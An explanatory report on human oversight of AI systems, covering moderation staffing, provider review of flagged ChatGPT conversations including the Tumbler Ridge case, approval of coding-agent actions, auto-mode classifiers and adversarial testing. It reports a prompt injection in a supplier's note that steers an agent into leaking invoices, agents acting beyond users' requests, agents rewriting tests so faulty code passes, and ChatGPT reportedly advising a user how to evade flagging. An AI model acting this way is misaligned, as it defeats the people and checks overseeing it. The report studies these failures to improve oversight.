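*TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reports that TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024. By the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, according to Social Media Today, a fall of 41%. In those six months it removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them automatically without human review. The remaining removals come to roughly 1,640 per moderator. Moderators also review material that they leave online, so their full workload was larger. These figures don't establish whether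 coverage fell, because better automation could have reduced the number of items that needed human review.

A platform's total number of moderators can hide gaps in particular languages. Kroet notes that TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese. INACH, a network of organisations that oppose online hate, compared reports from Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube and found very limited capacity for smaller languages. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators without breaking the figure down by language.

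The EU introduced a common format for these reports in July 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first reports in that format with a public database where the platforms record each moderation action. The table gives the actions platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms in the second half of 2025, with the precision and recall they claimed for their automated systems. YouTube's figures exclude advertisements.

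| Platform | Actions in its report | Actions in the database | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million | 98% | 94% |
| YouTube | 30.0 million | 0.2 million | 86% | 0.15% |

If Facebook's reported recall is accurate, its automated systems alone could lead reviewers to at most 52% of harmful posts, however many reviewers it hired. User reports could lead them to some of the rest. Facebook also reported 100% accuracy, which is possible after rounding because nearly all posts are harmless. In the worked example, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

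These figures are too unreliable for close comparisons. YouTube reported about 176 times as many actions as appear in the database, and its recall is so low that the company may have measured something different. Trujillo and colleagues found substantial inconsistencies at all eight platforms they studied. X listed more English-proficient moderators than it had moderators in total.

Chatbot companies have published less about staffing. OpenAI's narrative reports for 2024 and 2025 describe human review without giving a headcount, though the 2025 report refers readers to separate data files. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. According to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, the company made 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and 947 in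 the first half of 2024. Reviewers could be checking many more cases than the company reports, depending on how many false alarms they reject.

Reviewing user reports also takes staff. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a September 2025 test in which the campaign group posed as a 13-year-old girl and reported harmful replies from ChatGPT. The results don't show whether the cause was a shortage of reviewers or a fault in the reporting system, and a company can review a report without replying to it. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which should lead to more data. The service has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

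### What to do when reviewers are short

The table applies several responses to the worked example. The higher threshold removes the low band of flags. Machine triage uses the second filter from the clinic's example, which forwards 90% of the harmful flags and 10% of the harmless ones. The narrower product and the limited launch have the same rate of harm as the original.

| Response | Reviewers | Harmful outputs per day | Caught | Not caught |
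|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, flags taken at random | 20 | 1,000 | 264 | 736 |
| Higher threshold | 20 | 1,000 | 595 | 405 |
| Machine triage | 8 | 1,000 | 689 | 311 |
| Narrower product with half the outputs | 20 | 500 | 264 | 236 |
| Launch limited to 345,000 outputs a day | 20 | 345 | 264 | 81 |
| More staff | 58 | 1,000 | 765 | 235 |

Raising the threshold catches the same problems as reviewing the highest scores first, but it removes the low-scoring flags instead of leaving them in a backlog. A manager would see that reviewers had covered every flag and might not notice that recall had dropped from 90% to 70%. Reviewing the highest scores first is better because the developer can still sample the flags nobody reached.

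Policy changes can also shrink the workload. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites an analysis by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 after changing its policies. This drop doesn't mean that harmful posts became rarer.

**Machine triage** gives the best result per reviewer if the second model performs as well as assumed. If the model passed on only half of the harmful flags, reviewers would catch 383, far fewer than with ordering. Triage beats ordering only if the model passes on more than about 78% of them. Reviewers don't see the harmful flags that the model rejects, which may be the ones that the classifier also found difficult. The developer can use some of the staff time saved to check the rejected flags. Twelve free reviewers could read 4,320 of the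 18,072 rejected flags each day and would catch about 18 harmful ones if the model performed as expected. A much higher number would show that the model was failing. OpenAI appears to favour this general kind of automation. In another job notice, for an *Operations Enablement Program Manager*, it seeks someone who can use automation to "increase the leverage of human review".

**A narrower product** prevents much of the harm, although it doesn't increase the number of harmful outputs that reviewers catch. With half the outputs, 20 reviewers leave about as many harmful outputs uncaught as 58 would with the full product. The developer could narrow the product by returning approved articles for some questions, but an error in an article would reach everyone who asked. The developer also wouldn't see what happened to people whose questions the product no longer answered, some of whom would turn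 to a less careful chatbot.

**Reviewing only high-stakes outputs** puts reviewers where mistakes matter most, but it can still require many of them. If 1% of the chatbot's outputs were high-stakes, reviewing all 10,000 at one minute each would take 28 reviewers. At five minutes each, which is more realistic when a nurse has to look up a dose, it would take 139. Exempting favourable decisions, as Anthropic does for some benefits and insurance claims, reduces the load but leaves wrong approvals unreviewed. Outputs that the developer wrongly classes as low-stakes also go unreviewed.

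**A slower release** keeps traffic within the team's capacity. Twenty reviewers can review all the flags from about 345,000 outputs a day, or 276,000 at 80% utilisation. But rare harm takes longer to appear. At 276,000 outputs a day, a failure that occurs once in a million outputs would turn up about every four days, and the classifier might not flag it. Early users may also differ from later ones. If a launch were limited to hospital staff, the team would learn little about how worried patients phrase their questions.

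**More staff** is the only response in the table that gets a person to read every flag without shrinking the product, but it is also the most expensive. The 58 reviewers needed to read every flag would have no spare time for bursts, and keeping utilisation at 80% would take 73. Even then, reviewers would misjudge 135 harmful outputs and never see another 100 that the classifier didn't flag. The developer should therefore order the queue and try triage before hiring for full coverage. It has a stronger reason to hire for urgent cases and for languages with only one or two reviewers, where one person's absence can stop review.

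## How providers review flagged conversations themselves

Providers also review flagged conversations themselves, mainly to find misuse. Their decisions can lead to a user losing an account, a developer losing access to the model or the police going to someone's home.

### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence on ChatGPT:

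1. Automated tools look for warning signs in what users write and how they behave. The tools include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation, and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time.
3. The reviewer dismisses the flag, finds a violation or escalates the case.
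4. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI closes the account. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
5. A small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria and, in difficult cases, advice from mental health and behavioural experts.
6. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

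According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, ChatGPT directs suicidal users to a helpline, and OpenAI doesn't automatically tell the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent after its system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced new penalties short of a ban for attempts to obtain sexual material about children, as Kumari describes in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. When the system flags an attempt, ChatGPT shows a warning, removes the conversation and locks the user out for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to longer suspensions, account closure and a report to the police.

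The same announcement included an image classifier that, in OpenAI's early tests, sent 48% fewer images to reviewers while finding about as many abusive ones. If the old system flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find the 100, raising precision from 10% to 19%.

Anthropic's Safeguards Team designs the company's detection and monitoring. Anthropic may warn, suspend or ban users who break its rules, and banned users can appeal, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Anthropic doesn't specify there which of these decisions a person makes.

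### Microsoft's automated review and its opt-out

Unlike OpenAI's ChatGPT reviewers, who deal with individual users, Microsoft's abuse monitoring on Azure deals with customers, who are mostly developers. According to a July 2025 version of its documentation, Microsoft scores patterns in each customer's traffic. The score rises with the amount and severity of harmful content and with signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts.

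Another model reviews flagged text first, and a Microsoft employee may review it if that model's confidence is too low or the automated review isn't available. The employee needs a manager's approval for temporary access and must use a secure workstation. For services that customers run in the European Economic Area, the employee must also be located there.

This arrangement keeps most flagged text away from human readers, but if the model wrongly clears an abusive customer with high confidence, no employee has a reason to look at the case.

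Microsoft customers who meet additional eligibility criteria can apply for "modified abuse monitoring". Once Microsoft approves the application, its employees no longer review the customer's prompts and outputs. A hospital or law firm might apply, for instance, if it has no right to let Microsoft's staff read what its patients or clients have written. Microsoft warns that detection of abuse "may be less accurate" without human review, but doesn't say how much less.

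Lower accuracy can hurt the customer as well as the public. Suppose the clinic opts out, and many of its patients write about overdoses. An employee would realise that the messages came from a medical service, but software might count them as recurring self-harm content. Microsoft advises customers who opt out to be ready to respond to its notices, so that they can avoid an interruption of service if possible. A developer who opts out should also have its own staff look for misuse, because nobody at Microsoft will read the conversations.

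### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, a ChatGPT user in Canada described scenes of gun violence over several days. OpenAI's automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed the case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police.

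The managers decided not to, because the company concluded that the conversations didn't meet its requirement of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI banned the account for breaking its usage policy. The user then used a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users failed to detect.

On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and a teaching assistant and wounded 27 people before killing herself, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Canadian province seeks legal action against OpenAI in school shooting case*. OpenAI found her second account after her name became public and gave it to the police.

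In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), confirmed the detection, the review and the ban. She said OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if it discovered the account today. The company had made its criteria more flexible because someone planning an attack may not mention the target, means and timing to ChatGPT. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds.

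O'Leary wrote that work with outside experts on the new criteria had begun "several months ago", which would put it before the shooting. If OpenAI had reread its recent borderline cases under the new criteria, it might have referred the June account in time. OpenAI has since reviewed past cases, according to a statement from the minister's office in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. The office also said it was too early to call the company's measures sufficient and that the Canadian AI Safety Institute was still reviewing OpenAI's practices.

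### Detection, judgement and the referral rule

OpenAI's system detected the first account but missed the second. O'Leary doesn't explain why it missed the returning user. Narcity cites a report by the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised her on how to word her messages so the system wouldn't flag her again. If that is correct, better reviewers would not have helped with the second account, because no reviewer saw it. OpenAI would have needed better detection of returning users, or classifiers that recognise disguised threats.

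The dispute over judgement concerns the first account. Plaintiffs who sued in September 2026 claim that an internal safety team recommended referral and company leaders vetoed it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI denies that the executive the plaintiffs blame was involved in the original decision, and rejects the suggestion that the people making these decisions don't prioritise safety. British Columbia has also sued, claiming that following the human reviewers' advice could have prevented the attack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

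If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers recognised the danger and their managers overruled them. The formula for the share of harmful outputs caught would then need another factor, the share of recognised cases on which the company acts. Raising that share would require changing who makes the final decision or the rule they apply, rather than training reviewers to spot threats more accurately.

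OpenAI says that its reviewers and managers correctly applied the criteria of the time, but that those criteria were too narrow. The company accepts that the same conversations would now lead to a referral, so the choice of threshold at least partly explains why they didn't then. The published evidence doesn't settle whether the managers also misjudged the case under the old criteria. Mother Jones reports that the user had discussed attacking a real shopping mall, so she may have named at least a target.

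Another drawback of a narrow rule is that reviewers see only the conversation, while the police may know much more. Police had previously held the shooter under British Columbia's Mental Health Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*, and the plaintiffs allege that the authorities had temporarily removed guns from her home. Officers with that information might have taken the ChatGPT conversations more seriously than OpenAI's managers did. But the police had already intervened at least once without preventing the attack, so a referral might not have stopped it.

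With a lower threshold, providers also report more harmless people to the police. Mint, an Indian newspaper relaying a later Wall Street Journal report, describes a Texas teenager who role-played a shooting at his school in detail and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI debated the case and didn't report him. As far as its employees know, he hasn't committed any violence. That doesn't show the decision was right, since a small chance of a massacre can justify a referral even if most such users never hurt anyone.

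### What the published figures show

Mint, citing unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases to the police each year. It also reports that OpenAI's investigators argued for far more referrals at a meeting in summer 2025. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of the year (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

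Two hundred a quarter is 800 a year, or about 27 to 53 times the earlier rate. Looser criteria probably explain some of the increase, but more users, better detection or a different way of counting could also contribute. OpenAI didn't publish figures for earlier quarters that would help separate these causes.

The announcement also left out how many users and conversations the referrals came from, which countries were involved, and how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Press reports put ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million, so 200 referrals is about one for every 4.5 million users. Referral is therefore rare, but this rate doesn't show what share of dangerous users OpenAI finds. Working that out would require knowing how many accounts the software flagged, how many a person reviewed, how many the reviewers escalated, and how many attackers had used ChatGPT without OpenAI noticing.

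OpenAI claims that its referrals help disrupt violent plots, and cites two news reports. One concerns a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was free again on 13 August, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. These dates put his arrest in June, so the referral can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The arrest alone doesn't show whether the referral prevented a murder or was a false alarm.

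Anthropic reports that between July and December 2025 it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. That is 3.3% of appeals and roughly one in 850 bans, assuming the appeals concern bans from the same six months.

The share of bans that were wrong may be higher than the one in 850 that Anthropic overturned, because many people banned by mistake may not have appealed, and the reviewer of an appeal can repeat the original error. The total number of bans also includes those for breaches of Anthropic's terms of service and of its rules on where Claude is available, so many may have had nothing to do with harmful outputs. Anthropic doesn't give the total number of accounts. It also doesn't say how many accounts reviewers examined and left open, so readers can't tell how often its software raises false alarms.

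| Figure | Period | Origin | Main figures missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 30 police referrals a year | Before summer 2025 | Unnamed sources, relayed by Mint | Cases considered, outcomes |
| Over 200 police referrals | July to September 2026 | OpenAI, reported by Rijo | Flagged and reviewed accounts, countries, outcomes |
| 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals, 1,700 overturned | July to December 2025 | Anthropic | All accounts, reasons for bans, reviewed accounts left open |

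OpenAI's other published counts can't fill the gaps. Its *Report on Child Safety Reporting* notes that several of the company's reports of child sexual exploitation can concern the same user or image. OpenAI makes far more of these reports than referrals over violence, presumably in part because software can match a known illegal image, whereas someone has to interpret a threat.

Police and other authorities also ask OpenAI for user data, separately from the company's own referrals. OpenAI received 794 such requests in the first half of 2026, including 28 emergency requests. In the previous six months it received 309, including 10 emergency requests, and disclosed data in only one of those 10, according to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*.

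OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with a report covering the second half of 2026. Rijo points out that the company hasn't committed to including particular figures, such as referrals by country or the number of bans.

### The privacy argument and the reply

In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that a "small team trained on our usage policies" reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others, and that the company might tell the police. Al-Sibai reports in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that many users were furious. The German news site heise online reports in *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* that it asked OpenAI whether this meant the company scanned all conversations.

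People tell chatbots things that they might otherwise tell only a therapist. If they expect a stranger to read their violent fantasies and perhaps call the police, some will stop sharing them, including people whom a calm reply might have helped. According to Mint, OpenAI's legal team argued internally for more privacy, and the company pointed to the distress that unannounced police visits cause young people and their families. Reviewers can also mistake fiction for a plan, and the police may keep a file even after the mistake is cleared up.

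The investigators at OpenAI still wanted more referrals, and the Tumbler Ridge case partly supports them. Reading a conversation and reporting it are separate intrusions, and OpenAI's staff had already read the shooter's messages. Deciding not to refer her didn't spare her that intrusion and only kept the information from people who might have been able to act on it.

Wider review is harder to justify on privacy grounds because lowering the flagging threshold exposes more harmless conversations to reviewers. OpenAI limits reviewers' access and requires confidentiality, which reduces the harm from each reading but not the number of people affected. Automated measures can avoid some of this exposure. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may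 pause the account after several such chats. Another option is to alert a parent instead of calling the police, but a parent can't investigate an imminent attack and may be one of the people in danger.

On balance, privacy is a much better argument against reading more conversations than against reporting a case that trained staff have already read and consider dangerous. How far to lower the threshold for reporting depends on how many referred users turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI hasn't published that number.

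Governments may take some of these choices away from the companies. Canada's proposed Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. It wasn't yet law in late September 2026, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general also wants changes to the Criminal Code, but the law professor Robert Diab told the Canadian Press that existing offences and the bill would be enough. In the United States, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports.

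### People who read chats to improve the model

People other than safety reviewers also read users' conversations. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media revealed that OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to read excerpts from real ChatGPT conversations, in an effort called Project Lily. International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* summarises the findings. The contractors write down what the user was trying to do and then rate several possible replies from one to seven. They aim to make ChatGPT less flattering and more restrained, among other changes in style.

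| | Safety review at OpenAI | Project Lily |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Flagged for possible misuse | Excerpts of ordinary use |
| Readers | Staff trained on the usage policies | Contractors |
| Decision | Dismiss, ban, escalate or refer | Score the replies |
| User's identity | Tied to an account | No username; software removes names and contact details |
| User's choice | OpenAI describes no opt-out | On by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts; users can switch it off |

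Users are not fully anonymous in Project Lily. OpenAI acknowledged to 404 Media that its filter can miss unusual identifying details, especially in short conversations. The contractors also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include a location. The setting is off by default for business and education accounts, but switching it off doesn't protect earlier conversations. Anthropic told 404 Media that it uses human review to improve Claude only for users who have opted in, and Google has disclosed a similar programme.

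A developer or user who reads that "humans may review conversations" therefore needs to know which kind of review the phrase refers to. Project Lily might make ChatGPT's typical replies safer by making them less flattering, but its contractors do a different job from the team that reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account. They score replies without seeing a username, so a contractor who came across a threat couldn't tell who had made it.

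## Human approval of generated code and agent actions

Agents use other software to run commands, change files or send messages. Someone who reads a wrong answer may still doubt it or ask someone else before acting on it, but an agent's action, such as deleting a file, takes effect immediately. The person approving the action therefore has to predict its effects, and a single task can require dozens of these decisions.

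*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Among the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved losses that the user couldn't fully recover. Weak human review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the permission request contained too little information. People mostly post when something goes badly wrong, so these reports don't show how often agents cause harm.

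### What the person approves

When an agent asks to run a script with a command such as `python3 setup.py`, most products show the user only that single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). To decide well, the user needs to know which files the script will change, whether she can reverse the changes and whether they belong to the task she set. The command shows none of this, and approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

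If the user approves a command, the agent runs it immediately, usually with the user's own access rights. Many approval requests also include an option not to be asked again. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, OpenAI's coding agent Codex asks to replace a word in one file, and the user can choose to allow the same editing command from then on, even though that command can also change other files.

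If a user refuses an action, the agent may try another way to do the same thing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend that software let users refuse either a single action or a whole approach. If the user can edit the request, for instance to correct a recipient, the software has to run exactly the edited version and ask again if the agent changes it.

Even a full description of one action may not be enough for a person to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoices into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, so nothing in the request looks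 wrong.

They tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, each of whom saw one kind and decided on six harmful and six harmless actions:

| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
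| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of stating the combined effect is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. The volunteers saw only correct statements, but the software that would produce these statements in practice detected 89% of violations in a separate test, so a user relying on it would sometimes not be alerted to a violation.

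### Approval fatigue

People who face many approval requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Of 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users read requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" to stop the requests.

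Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

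Anthropic had an outside vendor test 1,053 paid professionals. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Those results probably understate what a careful programmer would catch, because the participants worked in a test environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs. The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, but people who reached 50 requests quickly may also have been the ones clicking without reading. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a person who sees every command provides a reliable check.

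### Automated checks that replace some requests

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its paid plans. In this mode the agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without asking the user. A classifier checks riskier actions, such as most commands and anything that reaches outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

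The classifier has two stages. A quick first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic measured both on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Excessive actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
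| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't clearly agreed to overwriting the code's shared history.

Asking the user would be most useful in these cases, because she knows what she meant. Anthropic could ask her about actions that the first stage flags and the second stage clears. By these figures, she would be asked about roughly 8% of ordinary actions and 10% of excessive ones. If she caught only 13.6% of the excessive ones, as the paid testers did with dangerous commands, the overall miss rate would barely change. If she caught 80%, it would fall from 17% to about 9%.

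The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier would have allowed, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

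OpenAI has made a similar change. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a Codex mode in which a second agent decides whether to allow actions outside the sandbox, which limits what the first agent can reach. In this mode, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval. OpenAI's documentation for the mode, *Auto-review*, advises developers who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, and to add narrow permissions, such as permission to run one kind of test.

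### Every action, risky actions or a plan

Asking about every action gives a careful user the most chances to stop a mistake, but it also takes the most attention. Hossain and colleagues' most informative requests took about twice as long to judge as the plainest ones, so an agent that asks half as often can use the most informative requests without taking more of the user's time.

Reducing the number of approval requests doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading her bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

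| Who decided | Requests per person | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18 | 60% |
| The user, after a model had approved 8 harmless actions | 10 | 54% |
| Rules that the user had set for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 40% |

The model passed all seven excessive actions to the user for approval, so people who got fewer requests had the same chances to block them, and they were no better at doing so. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause much fatigue. The people who set rules mostly chose "ask me" and approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when asked. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment didn't test this.

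A developer can instead require approval only for actions that are hard or impossible to reverse. For everything else, the software needs a way to undo mistakes. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. But sending a message or showing an agent a password can't be undone, so the software has to request approval beforehand. It also has to recognise such actions, which is difficult when the harm depends on earlier steps, as with the auditor's file.

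Users can also approve a plan before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though many of those rejections may concern a plan's quality rather than its safety. A plan can't cover what the agent finds while working, such as the malicious note in the invoice example. The software therefore still has to stop the agent from departing from the approved plan.

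The case for fewer approval requests is strongest for routine programming, where the user can reverse most changes and the realistic alternative is often no checking. It is much weaker for a user who reads each request, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for such a user. Both of Anthropic's posts recommend human review for high-stakes infrastructure. OpenAI requires human review for high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, and an automated check can't meet that requirement. A clinic could reasonably let an agent rearrange draft leaflets unsupervised but require a nurse to approve every message to a patient.

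### Reviewing the code afterwards

When an agent asks fewer questions during its work, the check at the end matters more. In programming, this check is usually the review of a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague reads before the author merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI.

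By the end, active developers were producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the target. He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase, about 1.46 times, to AI use itself. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
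| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. If the shares and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting period, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

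The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, called reverts, stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers also weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden increase in obvious faults. But someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, and fewer people were reading the code. Programmers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new. Undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to maintain in two years wouldn't affect the revert rate.

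The company had unlimited AI tools and a public target, so its experience may be extreme. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use, but that gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. These developers' rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

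*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) is more reassuring. The typical project it studied merged almost no pull requests without review. Among projects that do skip reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of changes that reorganised code and 25% of bug fixes, which suggests that programmers save their attention for changes they consider risky. Skipping review of tests is questionable, however, because some of the incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected involved agents that rewrote a test so that faulty code would pass. A reviewer who reads only the code will then see that the test passed and have less reason to look for the fault.

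## How adversarial testing is carried out

An adversarial test begins with written rules about what the product must not do, because testers need them to know what to report as a failure. The testers then try to make the product break the rules, raters or software label the outputs, and the developer fixes what it can and tests again. Google's published guide to this work is mostly about building a set of test prompts and labelling the outputs, while Microsoft's is mostly about organising the people involved.

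### Deciding what counts as a failure

Google advises developers to write a policy that lists the outputs the product must not produce, and to test for every way the product could break it. The clinic's policy might forbid telling a patient to change a dose, naming a diagnosis or revealing another patient's details. The clinic should also list how people will use the product, including less common cases such as a parent asking on behalf of a child, because the product may follow a rule in one situation but not in another.

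Without a clear policy, a test can count acceptable outputs as failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 prompts that were supposed to elicit breaches of the major providers' usage policies. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of those policies forbids. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one would clearly have led to a breach of OpenAI's policy if the model had complied. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. The original study had nevertheless reported that more than 80% of attacks in this category succeeded against two OpenAI models.

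### Choosing the testers

Microsoft recommends recruiting people with security experience and an adversarial mindset, ordinary users who had no part in building the product, and experts in its subject. Each group notices different problems. A security specialist might get a clinic's chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions but overlook a wrong dose, which a pharmacist would spot. A parent could cause a failure by misspelling a medicine's name, which neither of them would have thought to try.

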